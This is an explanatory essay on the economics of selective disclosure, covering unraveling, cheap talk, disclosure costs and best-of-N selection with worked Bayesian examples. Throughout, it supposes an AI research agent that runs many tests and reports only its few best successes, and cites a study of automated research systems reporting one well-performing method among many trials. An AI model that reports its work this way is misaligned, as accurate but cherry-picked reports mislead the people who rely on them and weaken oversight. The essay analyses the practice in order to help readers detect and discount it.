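# Selective disclosure: how to weigh true facts chosen by an interested adviser

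## Why accurate facts can mislead

Selective disclosure means choosing which true facts to show another person. Economists study it as a game in which a sender, who holds the facts, chooses which ones to show a receiver. The receiver knows less, sees only the chosen facts, and then makes a decision that matters to the sender as well. Such situations are common. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda (2006) lists a financial adviser who earns a commission on one fund, a doctor who profits if the patient picks a particular treatment, and an academic author who would not fabricate results but can be choosy about which ones to present. Each of them can mislead a listener without saying anything false. Economists use the game to study how much of the truth a careful listener can still work out.

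Suppose an AI research agent, which plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results, has tested a new method many times. Its write-up describes three successful tests. All three are real, and anyone who reruns the code gets the same outcome. What should a reader believe about the method?

Suppose an agent's write-up accurately reports three successful tests of a method. If the agent ran only three tests, the successes are good evidence that the method works. If it ran forty and a colleague picked three at random, they are equally good evidence. But if it ran forty and picked the three itself, even a poor method would almost certainly have produced three successes to report, so the reader learns almost nothing. The reader needs to know how many tests the agent ran and who chose these three, and the write-up includes neither.

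*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research autonomously, describes how an accurate result could mislead. A system tries many machine-learning methods on the same test data, then reports only one that performed well. Human researchers can do this too, but an automated system tries methods much faster and so has more results to choose from. The finished paper may show no sign of the other trials. A log of every trial would reveal them, so the study's test for this fault requires systems to record the plan, code and results of each attempt.

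### What the sender can and cannot prove

A verifiable fact, such as a successful test that anyone can rerun, is one that the sender can prove or withhold but cannot invent or alter. The sender usually cannot prove that nothing is missing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023) models a sender who runs experiments in private and can credibly disclose the outcome of each one, but cannot show that he has disclosed them all. The expert in Dziuda's model is in the same position, and the decision maker does not know how many arguments exist.

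A sender's room for choice depends on how many facts he holds (the pool size, N) and how many he shows, or has room to show (K). *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) uses N and K to separate two ways of leaving things out. Concealment is showing less than one could, so that the receiver can see that something is missing. If she knows that an agent ran three tests and the write-up describes two, she can ask about the third. Selection is filling the available space with the most favourable facts from a larger pool. An agent with forty tests and room for three can do this without leaving a visible gap.

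Advisers can often present only a limited number of facts, which makes selection easy. Newspapers have a fixed amount of column space, advertisers pay for every second of attention, and many colleges cap the number of recommendation letters. The receiver's patience can also set the limit, since few people will read forty test reports. Farina and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer choosing what to put before the court, and they cite earlier work which found that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. The performance figures in such an advertisement can be accurate even though the company chose which funds to show.

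How a sender uses this freedom depends on what he wants. A persuader is a sender who wants one particular decision whatever the facts. The research agent is a persuader if its training or instructions reward a positive finding whether or not the method works. In Dziuda's model, the sender is either a persuader or an honest expert who shows everything, and the decision maker cannot tell in advance which.

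### Lying, cheap talk and framing

Selective disclosure can deceive, but it is different from lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false with the intention that the other person believe it. The entry also gives an example of a misleading statement that does not meet this definition. John, who is dating Mary, asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a palter. It is also a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A minority of writers count truthful statements made in order to deceive as lies, and some count deliberate silence too.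 The game theory is the same whichever definition is right.

Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) formally distinguishes a true message from the whole truth. Each message has an accepted meaning, which is a set of possible states of the world. The message is a lie if the actual state is outside that set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth only if the set contains no other state. "At least three tests succeeded" is true both of an agent with three successes in three tests and of one with three successes in forty.

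Cheap talk means claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low and can tell the employer either. Suppose she would prefer a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. Then she has no reason to misreport, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she would say her ability is high in both cases, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, the employer can still believe rough statements about her ability, but not precise ones.

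A persuader's verifiable facts may be informative even though their cheap talk is worthless. A research agent trying to promote a method would write "this method works well" even if the method were bad. Successful runs that anyone can repeat are better evidence, because a bad method has fewer of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places the two kinds of model at opposite ends of a continuum. In verifiable-disclosure games the sender can withhold information but not lie, while in cheap-talk games he can lie freely without direct penalty.

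Framing changes how a fact is described without changing the fact. *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988) reports that people rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", though the effect shrank once they had tasted the meat. Each label can be worked out from the other, so neither hides anything. "Three of ten tests succeeded" and "seven of ten tests failed" are likewise two framings of the same result. Saying only that "three tests succeeded" is selective disclosure, because it leaves out the total and the reader cannot work it out.

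### Bayes' rule and the three successes

To say how much a report should move a reader, one needs a rule for changing beliefs in the light of evidence. Bayes' rule does this, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) puts the rule, one multiplies:

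odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The entry's example uses American mortality in 2000. A randomly chosen American had a probability of 0.00873 of dying that year, which gives odds of about 0.0088. Learning that the person was 75 or older has a likelihood ratio of 10.12, which raises the odds to about 0.089 and the probability to 0.082. The probability is still low despite the strong evidence because it started very low.

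Suppose the research agent's method is either good or bad. A good method succeeds in 70% of tests and a bad one in 30%. Before seeing any results, the reader gives the method a one-half probability of being good, so the prior odds are 1. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a failure has one of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Whether the method is good or bad, the tests are independent, so their ratios multiply.

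| Complete record of tests | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method is good |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Two successes | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Three successes | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| Three successes and seven failures | 0.034 | 0.03 |

Three successes from three tests thus raise the reader's probability that the method is good from 0.5 to 0.93. A more doubtful reader who started at 0.1 would apply the same ratio of 12.7 and end at 0.59. The last row of the table adds seven failures to the three successes in the row above, and a reader who sees all ten results should be nearly sure that the method is bad.

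All these figures assume that the reader sees the complete record. When the agent chooses what to show, Bayes' rule still holds, but the evidence is now that the agent *showed* her three successes. The likelihood ratio has to compare the probability of being shown three successes under a good method with the probability under a bad one. Both probabilities depend on how many tests there were and how the agent picks from them, so the figure of 12.7, which is correct for a complete record of three successes, can be badly wrong for a selective report. For example, if the agent would have shown three successes in either case, the ratio is 1 and her belief should not change.

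### Equilibrium

The reader therefore needs a view of how the sender chooses which facts to disclose, but the sender's choice depends on how he expects the reader to respond. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where each side does its best given the other's strategy and beliefs follow from those strategies.

An agent has results from forty tests and room to report three, and the reader knows both numbers. If she takes the report at face value, an agent that wants to persuade her will show three successes whenever it has them. Her belief of 0.93 is then a mistake, because bad methods produce the same report almost every time. This is not an equilibrium, because her beliefs do not fit what the agent does. If she instead expects the three best results and discounts them accordingly, the agent cannot gain by swapping a success for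 a failure or leaving a space empty, since either would lower her estimate. The agent therefore keeps showing its best three and her expectation is correct, so this is an equilibrium. Farina and colleagues prove that in their model an equilibrium of this kind exists for every pool size and every number shown.

The standard version of the idea is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) defines for a disclosure game. The sender chooses the message that serves him best. The receiver forms her beliefs by Bayes' rule from her prior and the sender's strategy, then chooses the best action given those beliefs. Because the facts are verifiable, she must also rule out every state in which the sender could not have sent the message she received, even if she never expected that message. For example, a reader who sees three proven successes cannot go on believing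 that the method has never worked.

A game can have several equilibria, and Farrell and Rabin warn that an equilibrium may be an implausible prediction of what people would do. Every cheap-talk game, for instance, has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, even if the two have identical interests.

Readers can be misled even in equilibrium. A reader who discounts correctly is right on average. Of all the methods to which she gives a 0.6 probability of being good, 60% are good. But she may still be far off in a particular case. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. Suppose that the method is bad and the full log would have made this plain. An agent that shows three successes instead deceives the reader by Sobel's definition if they leave her more hopeful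 than the log would have, even if she knows that the agent always shows its best results.

### What a reader could infer, and what readers do infer

This raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first, which is a matter for theory, is what an ideally skeptical reader could infer from the chosen facts. A skeptical reader lowers her estimate because of what the sender could have shown but did not. What she can infer depends on what she knows about the facts he had to choose from, his aims and the space he had to fill.

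Experiments can show what real readers infer from selected facts. Farina and colleagues had students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The sender, who gained when the receiver thought red more likely, could show one ball. If he had drawn only one ball and it was an A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.82 for red, which matched the receivers' average guess. If he had drawn fifty, he would almost always have an A to show from either urn, so if he always showed his best ball, an A should leave the receiver's estimate at about 0.50. The average guess was 0.64. Part of the difference was justified, because some senders were reluctant to show an A when the urn was yellow, which made an A more informative than the theory predicts. But even given how senders actually behaved,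 guesses in the fifty-ball game were about ten points too high on a 100-point scale, and receivers were too optimistic on average in all six versions of the experiment.

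## Full disclosure through skepticism, and the premises it needs

Under some conditions, a skeptical receiver can learn everything the sender knows, even though the sender is free to withhold any of it. Economists call the argument unraveling, because each sender who discloses makes those who stay silent look worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked it out for a seller and his customers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a game-theoretic version.

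Suppose an independent laboratory grades a product from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally likely. The seller holds the laboratory's certificate. He can show it or keep it in a drawer, but he cannot forge one. The buyer pays more the higher she thinks the grade is, and she knows that he has the certificate. If every seller kept quiet, she would estimate the grade at 3, the average. But sellers would not all keep quiet:

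1. A seller with a 5 gains by showing it, because her estimate rises from 3 to 5. Silence therefore means at most a 4.
2. The grades from 1 to 4 average 2.5, so a seller with a 4 now gains by showing it. Silence means at most a 3.
3. The grades from 1 to 3 average 2, so a seller with a 3 shows it. Silence means at most a 2.
4. A seller with a 2 would get an estimate of 1.5 by staying silent, so he shows his certificate as well.
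5. Only the seller with a 1 is left. The buyer reads silence as a 1, and he gets the same price whether he speaks or not.

Nobody has to live through these steps. Buyer and seller can each work through them in advance, and the seller then discloses straight away.

A seller can also make statements that are true but vague. Grossman imagines a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100. If he labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, she should conclude that the box is empty. Both conclusions follow from the assume-the-worst rule, under which the receiver takes the quality to be the lowest consistent with what the sender has disclosed. She can apply the rule without knowing how common each quality is or having any past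 experience of the seller.

Milgrom's proof treats all the grades together. A seller can always prove his true grade, so in equilibrium the buyer never underestimates it. A buyer who follows Bayes' rule is also right on average, so her estimates across all sellers must average 3, as the true grades do. Since no estimate is too low and the average is correct, no estimate can be too high.

The proof requires the buyer to act on a certificate when she sees one. Milgrom notes another equilibrium in which she resolves to ignore every report, so the salesman says nothing informative. He rejects it as unnatural because a buyer would hurt herself by ignoring a precise and relevant certificate.

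It is fairly obvious that good sellers will disclose when they compete with bad ones. Grossman thought it remarkable that a monopolist would also disclose, even one who will never deal with the buyer again. Under his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

### Many attributes

Most products have several characteristics that matter to a buyer, so Grossman treats quality as a list of them. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has N pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. A skeptical buyer can assume the worst about every item the salesman leaves out.

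For example, suppose the laboratory grades a bicycle helmet from 1 to 5 on impact protection, ventilation and durability, and the buyer cares about the total. The seller shows only a 5 for ventilation. The buyer counts the two missing grades as 1 each and values the helmet at 7 out of 15. If the impact grade were 2, the seller could raise her estimate to 8 by showing it. Showing any grade above 1 would raise her estimate, so he shows everything except perhaps the 1s, which she has already assumed. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

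*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that one interested adviser may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the adviser's preferences. Competing advisers are therefore not always needed, contrary to a common belief. If the decision-maker lacks the sophistication or the knowledge, adding rival advisers does not generally solve the problem, though it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

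Full disclosure by a single sender therefore depends on several premises:

- The receiver knows which facts exist, so she notices when one is missing.
- She knows which way the sender wants to move her.
- She knows that the sender holds the facts and can prove them.
- Disclosure is free, and all the facts fit in the space available.
- She reasons the argument through, and the sender expects her to.

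### When the receiver does not know what exists, or what the sender wants

A buyer who does not know that laboratories test helmets for durability will not notice that the durability grade is missing. She cannot assume the worst about an attribute she has never thought of, so a seller whose helmet scored 1 can hide the grade without lowering her opinion of the helmet.

The buyer needs to know how many facts there are, as well as what kinds. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests relaxing this by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue the idea. If an AI research agent chose its own tests, a reader of its write-up can't verify that it reported them all, because she has no list of tests to check the write-up against.

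The second premise fails if the receiver does not know whose side the sender is on. Suppose an appraiser holds a product's certificate, which gives a grade from 1 to 5. He may work for the owner, who wants a high estimate, or for a rival bidder, who wants a low one. The receiver thinks the two are equally likely, and the appraiser can only show the certificate or say nothing.

Suppose she reads silence as a 3. The owner's appraiser then shows a 4 or a 5 and hides a 1 or a 2, while the bidder's appraiser does the reverse. Either may as well stay silent about a 3. The unreported grades range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so her reading is correct on average and the unraveling never starts. She is still wrong by one or two grades in four cases out of ten. Assuming the worst would not help her, because if she read silence as a 1, the bidder's appraiser would keep quiet about a 5.

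### When the sender may have nothing to show

Company managers are widely believed to have annual earnings forecasts that they do not publish. A company might keep some information secret because competitors could use it. But *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers also withhold information that would change the share price if released but would not change the company's future earnings. If unraveling is right, they should disclose it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) observes that most existing theories predicted full disclosure whenever managers could make credible announcements.

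The explanation in the 1985 paper is that investors cannot be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

A simple version has an exact solution. Quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the sender is informed, meaning he knows the quality and can prove it. Otherwise he does not know the quality and cannot prove his ignorance. The sender wants the receiver's estimate of quality to be as high as possible.

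Call her estimate after silence t. An informed sender with quality q gets an estimate of q if he discloses and t if he does not, so he discloses when q is above t and stays silent when it is below. The cutoff is therefore equal to the estimate itself. Silence can come from two groups:

- uninformed senders, with probability 1 − p and average quality 1/2;
- informed senders with quality below t, with probability pt and average quality t/2.

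Her estimate has to equal the average quality of the two groups together:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If p is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.707/1.707, or 0.414. If p is 0.9, it is 0.316/1.316, or 0.240.

| Probability that the sender is informed | Cutoff, and estimate after silence | Probability of silence | Probability that a silent sender is hiding something |
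|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Unraveling begins in this model but stops early. If p were 1, the receiver would start by estimating a silent sender's quality at 0.5, everyone above 0.5 would disclose, and her estimate would fall to 0.25, then to 0.125, and on towards zero. When p is 0.5, the same steps lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.417 and then to 0.414, where it settles. Uninformed senders must stay silent however low her estimate gets, and their average quality of 0.5 keeps it from falling further.

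This helps informed senders with poor quality and hurts uninformed senders. When 90% of senders are informed (p = 0.9), an uninformed sender gets an estimate of 0.240, although the average quality of uninformed senders is 0.5. Even when 99% are informed, the informed senders in the bottom 9% of quality still hide it.

A receiver who assumed the worst here, treating every silence as a value of zero, would underestimate silent senders by 0.414 on average when p is 0.5. If senders expected her to do this, every informed sender would disclose, only the uninformed would stay silent, and the correct estimate after silence would be 0.5.

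The same reasoning applies when a research agent's write-up does not mention a test on a second dataset. The agent may have run the test and left out an unfavorable result, or it may never have run it. The more likely the reader thinks it is that the agent ran the test, the more she should lower her estimate. She should therefore lower it more if the test takes the agent two minutes than if it takes a week.

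Jung and Kwon also describe how a manager's disclosure can reveal that he withheld information earlier. Suppose p is 0.5 and a manager who knows that quality is 0.3 says nothing, since 0.3 is below the cutoff of 0.414. Investors then learn from another source that quality is at most 0.4. The cutoff falls in proportion, to 0.4 × 0.414, or about 0.17. The manager now gains by proving that quality is 0.3, since investors expect worse. If they know that he has learned nothing new in the meantime, his disclosure proves that he was withholding the information before.

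A sender may also know only some of the facts, and then the receiver should be skeptical of what he shows as well as of his silence. *Module 4*, Jiang's lecture notes on communication between managers and markets, presents a 1994 model of this by Shin. Applied to the product graded 1 to 5, the model would have a separate test for whether the product reaches each grade. The seller has each result with some probability, independently of the others, and he shows the passes and hides the failures.

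Suppose the seller proves that the product is at least a 3. If the buyer thinks he has shown her everything he knows, she should estimate 4, the average of 3, 4 and 5. But he would have shown a pass on the test for grade 4 if he had one, so its absence suggests that he failed that test or doesn't have the result. If he has each result with probability 0.5, her estimate should be 3.57. If the probability is 0.9, it should be 3.11. If the probability is 1, it should be 3, the same as under the assume-the-worst rule. Jiang uses this probability to measure how much skepticism is warranted.

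### When disclosure is costly or space is short

Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added a known cost of disclosure. The sender might have to pay an auditor, for example, or the disclosed fact might help his competitors.

Suppose again that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and that every sender is informed but loses c, measured in units of quality, if he discloses. If senders below a cutoff t stay silent, their average quality is t/2. A sender at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If c is 0.1, everyone below 0.2 stays silent and the receiver estimates their quality at 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody gains by disclosing and the receiver keeps her original estimate of 0.5.

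Here she knows that a silent sender is hiding something. She also knows that her estimate is off by at most c, because silent senders have qualities between 0 and 2c and she estimates their quality at c. A small cost therefore does little damage to her estimate, while a small chance that the sender is uninformed, as in Dye's model, does more. With a cost of 0.01, only the bottom 2% of senders stay silent, compared with the bottom 9% of informed senders when there is a 1% chance that the sender is uninformed.

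Disclosure can also be expensive because the facts are hard to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. To show a patient the value of that work, he might have to teach the patient four years of medicine. He could say instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can easily verify that. If proof costs more than the difference in value between the best and the worst product, buyers cannot use disclosures to tell sellers apart.

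A guarantee can sometimes replace proof. A lawyer who cannot convey the quality of his past work can charge $10,000 if he wins and $1,000 if he loses. Grossman shows that if buyers dislike risk and cannot themselves affect the chance of failure, a seller who offers less than a full warranty gives them reason to think that what he sells is of low quality. A guarantee requires an outcome that both sides can observe later, such as a lost case or a car that breaks down.

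The argument fails when space is limited, even if disclosure is free. If there is room for only three facts, a fourth may be missing because it was bad or because it did not fit. Milgrom shows that when the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces.

### When the receiver does not reason it through

A naive buyer who sees no certificate assumes the grade is about average, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and she overestimates their grades. Receivers in the urn experiment by Farina and colleagues made a milder mistake of this kind. They discounted the ball the sender chose, but not by enough.

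Naive buyers can also make it harder for skeptical ones to learn the truth. Suppose 60% of buyers read silence as a 3, the rest reason correctly, and the seller cares about the average estimate. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, skeptical buyers estimate 1.5, and the average estimate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 2.4. A seller with a 2 therefore prefers silence, though he would disclose if all buyers were skeptical. The skeptics know the seller has a 1 or a 2 but cannot tell which. In this example, sellers with a 2 disclose if fewer than a third of buyers are naive.

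Skeptical buyers can make the opposite mistake if the seller does not realise that silence looks bad. A seller whose product is a 4 may then not show the certificate, and a buyer who assumes the worst will take the product for a 1.

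## Choosing the best few from a known number of facts

When a sender holds more facts than he has room to show, the receiver sees no gap, so unraveling cannot start. Farina and colleagues study this case with a version of Milgrom's model in which the number of facts and the room for them vary separately. The game runs as follows:

1. The sender learns the state of the world (for example, whether a method is good or bad) and sees N signals about it. The signals are noisy and independent of one another given the state, and better signals are relatively more likely in better states.
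2. He shows the receiver up to K of them.
3. She sees those signals and estimates the state. She wants to be accurate, while he wants her estimate to be as high as possible whatever the state.

Both players know N and K. In the equilibrium the paper studies, the sender shows his K best signals, and the receiver concludes that the unseen signals are no better than the worst one he showed. If he leaves a space empty, she concludes that all the unseen signals are of the lowest kind.

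The game has other equilibria. In one, the sender never shows anything because the receiver would treat any disclosure as a sign of a bad state. The sender cannot prove otherwise, since his signals are noisy. Farina and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that better evidence always raise the receiver's estimate. Every equilibrium that meets this requirement has the same outcome as the one where the sender shows his best K signals.

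### The discount for three successes

The earlier research agent has a method that succeeds in 70% of tests if it is good and 30% if it is bad. The agent runs N tests, and its write-up has room for only three results. It will report three successes whenever it has at least three, so the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a bad method was to produce at least three successes in N tests.

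If each test succeeds with probability s, the probability of at least three successes is 1 minus the probabilities of none, one and two:

1 − [(1 − s)^N + N·s·(1 − s)^(N−1) + ½N(N − 1)·s²·(1 − s)^(N−2)]

With ten tests this gives:

- for a good method, 1 − (0.000006 + 0.000138 + 0.001447) = 0.998;
- for a bad method, 1 − (0.0282 + 0.1211 + 0.2335) = 0.617.

The likelihood ratio is 0.998/0.617, or 1.62, and the probability that the method is good rises only from 0.5 to 0.62.

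| Tests run (N) | Good method has three successes to show | Bad method has three successes to show | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.027 | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.163 | 5.13 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.617 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With fifty tests, a bad method has fewer than three successes about four times in a million. The reader's probability is then 0.50000 to five decimals, so she learns practically nothing from the three successes.

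Assuming the worst gives the wrong answer here. A reader who counted the seven unseen tests out of ten as failures would put the probability at 0.03, when it should be 0.62. Assuming the worst worked for the bicycle helmet because a seller with a good grade could show it and prove the buyer wrong. An agent that has nine successes but can report only three cannot show the other six, so its report looks the same as one from an agent with exactly three.

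If the report includes a failure, the reader can work out the complete record. Suppose the agent ran ten tests and shows two successes and one failure. It would have shown a third success if it had one, so the other seven tests must also have failed. With two successes and eight failures, the likelihood ratio is (3/7)⁶, or about 0.006, and the probability that the method is good is also about 0.006. Taken at face value, the three reported results would be mildly good news, with a likelihood ratio of 2.33 and a probability of 0.70. About 38% of bad methods have fewer than three successes in ten tests, compared with 0.16% of good ones.

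### Why a larger pool can help at first

A larger pool makes three successes less convincing, but it doesn't always leave the reader worse informed. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) asked how much choice to give a sender who can verifiably disclose only part of what he knows. They found that limiting his choice makes disclosure more informative only under certain circumstances. As Farina and colleagues describe the result, when the sender shows one signal of two possible kinds, the receiver may become better informed with some increases in N and worse informed with others.

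The agent's tests illustrate this if the agent can report only one result. We can measure what the reader learns by the variance of her belief after the report. The variance is zero if the report is worthless, because her belief always stays at 0.5, and 0.25 if the report settles the question, because her belief moves to 0 or 1. The variance also equals how much the report reduces her expected squared error.

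| Tests run (N) | Chance that she sees a success | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure | Variance of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

Farina and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects. Going from one test to two raises a bad method's chance of having a success to show from 30% to 51%, which makes a success less convincing. They call this the imitation effect. But a failure now means that both tests failed, which is much stronger evidence against the method than one failed test. They call this the revelation effect, and at N = 2 it outweighs the imitation effect. By N = 10 a failure would be almost conclusive, but a bad method fails all ten tests less than 3% of the time, so the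 reader rarely sees one.

The same thing happens when the agent can show three results. The variance is 0.093 if it ran three tests, 0.121 if it ran five and 0.058 if it ran ten. So the reader learns more from the best three of five than from three tests with nothing left out, even though three successes raise her belief to only 0.84 in the first case, compared with 0.93 in the second.

A similar pattern appears in the urn game of Farina and colleagues, which has four kinds of ball. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the true state and the receiver's estimate. When the sender shows three balls, their theory predicts a correlation of 0.70 if he draws three, 0.85 if he draws ten and 0.24 if he draws fifty. When he shows one ball, the predictions are 0.48 if he draws one, 0.45 if he draws ten and 0.05 if he draws fifty. They prove that for any fixed number of balls shown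 (K), the correlation goes to zero as the number drawn (N) grows. Raising K while N stays the same always helps the receiver, because someone who sees the best three signals also knows which one is best.

A report can be more informative on average and still be worse for a particular decision. Suppose the reader will adopt the method only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.65. If the agent ran one test, a success would persuade her. If the agent ran two tests and showed only the better result, even a success would not persuade her.

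Degan, Li and Xie (2019) analyse a case of this kind in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, and also tested it in the laboratory. A treatment works at each of two sites with probability one half. The researcher privately learns whether it works at one site and then picks a site for the trial. If the treatment works at the site he knows about, he runs the trial there, and otherwise he runs it at the other. The trial therefore always shows the better of the two sites. If the evaluator accepts the treatment, she gains its average effect across both sites, minus a cost.

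If the researcher picks a site at random, a success implies an average effect of 3/4 and a failure implies 1/4. If he picks using private knowledge, a success implies 2/3 and a failure implies 0. At a cost of 0.3, his informed choice raises the evaluator's expected gain from 0.225 to 0.275, mostly because failures are rarer and she wrongly rejects less often. At a cost of 0.6, it lowers her expected gain from 0.075 to 0.05. At a cost of 0.7, she rejects whatever he shows her, and both would be better off if he had no private knowledge.

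### Scores instead of successes and failures

A large pool is useless in these examples because there is a best possible signal, and with enough tests both good and bad methods produce it. Finer-grained evidence can avoid this. If each test gives a numerical score with no maximum, the reader may still learn something from how high the best score is.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies the case where someone chooses the best few from a known number of facts. Its examples include examinations where candidates choose which questions to answer. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, a candidate draws two subjects and picks the one he prefers. The examiner sees only the subject he picked and wants to know whether she would learn more from one drawn at random.

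Suppose a test score equals the method's true quality plus random noise, and the agent reports the best of N scores. The reported score is then too high on average. If the reader knows N and the distribution of the noise, she can subtract the average excess. Her remaining error comes from how much the best score varies around its average. In the table below, the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1.

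| Distribution of the noise | One score | Best of 10 | Best of a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.59 | approaches 0 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Gumbel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. Subtracting this gives the reader an estimate about as precise as the average of three randomly chosen scores. With exponential noise, where errors are always upward and occasionally large, she would rather see one randomly chosen score than the best of ten.

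The difference comes from the upper tail of the distribution, which determines how often very large errors occur. Under normal noise, such errors are so rare that the best scores bunch together and the excess is easy to predict. Exponential noise has a thicker tail, so the best of ten may be slightly too high or far too high. The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between the two cases. Under Gumbel noise, taking the best of N shifts the distribution up by a constant proportional to log N and leaves its shape unchanged.

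Di Tillio and colleagues state the exact condition in terms of F(x), the probability that the noise is below x. If the logarithm of −log F(x) is concave in x, a larger pool makes one selected score more informative for any decision in which higher quality calls for a higher action. If it is convex, a larger pool makes the score less informative. When the sender shows several scores, those scores are correlated, and the result requires a stronger condition. A larger pool then helps if the logarithm of f(x)/F(x) is concave, where f is the density of the noise.

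How much the reader learns as the pool grows depends on the noise's hazard rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)). If this ratio grows without bound, as it does for normal noise, the reader eventually learns the exact quality. The ratio also grows without bound for any noise in the class studied that has a maximum, because the best of many scores then exceeds the true quality by almost exactly that maximum. Logistic noise has a bounded hazard rate, so a larger pool helps, but further increases soon add little.

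These results assume that the sender picks the best from a fixed pool. Di Tillio and colleagues compare this with truncation, where the receiver sees a score drawn at random from those above a cutoff. With normal noise, the score becomes more informative as the pool grows but less informative as the cutoff rises. The receiver can therefore learn more from an agent that reports its best result out of ten than from one that reports the first result to clear a threshold.

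A reader should probably not take much comfort from the normal case. She needs to know the shape of the upper tail, but she will seldom have good data on it because extreme scores are rare. The paper finds that a distribution arbitrarily close to one with an exponential tail can give full information in the limit. And if her scores are rounded into a few grades, each of which a bad method can reach, she again learns nothing from a very large pool.

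### If the reader is wrong about N or K

Farina and colleagues assume that both players know N and K so that mistakes about the pool size cannot explain the receivers' errors in the experiment. They acknowledge that outside the laboratory, the receiver often does not know these numbers, especially N, while the sender does.

Mistakes about N can lead to large errors. A reader who thinks the agent ran three tests when it ran ten will put the probability at 0.93 instead of 0.62. Her error is smaller if she thinks it ran ten when it ran fifty, because she will put the probability at 0.62 instead of 0.50. With normally distributed scores, the error keeps growing as the true N rises above her estimate. The best of a hundred scores is on average 2.51 too high, so a reader who subtracts 1.54, the correction for ten, overestimates quality by 0.97, nearly as much as the typical error in a single score.

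Di Tillio and colleagues find that when selection helps the receiver, it still does so if she is slightly unsure of the pool size, but greater uncertainty tends to harm her. With Gumbel noise, where selection neither helps nor harms a receiver who knows the pool size, any uncertainty about it harms her. They also consider an unwary receiver who expects one random score when the sender has picked the better of two. If the noise is symmetric and she was undecided to begin with, she wrongly accepts more often and wrongly rejects less often, and the two changes cancel exactly. As the pool grows, she accepts almost everything, which is no better than deciding without evidence.

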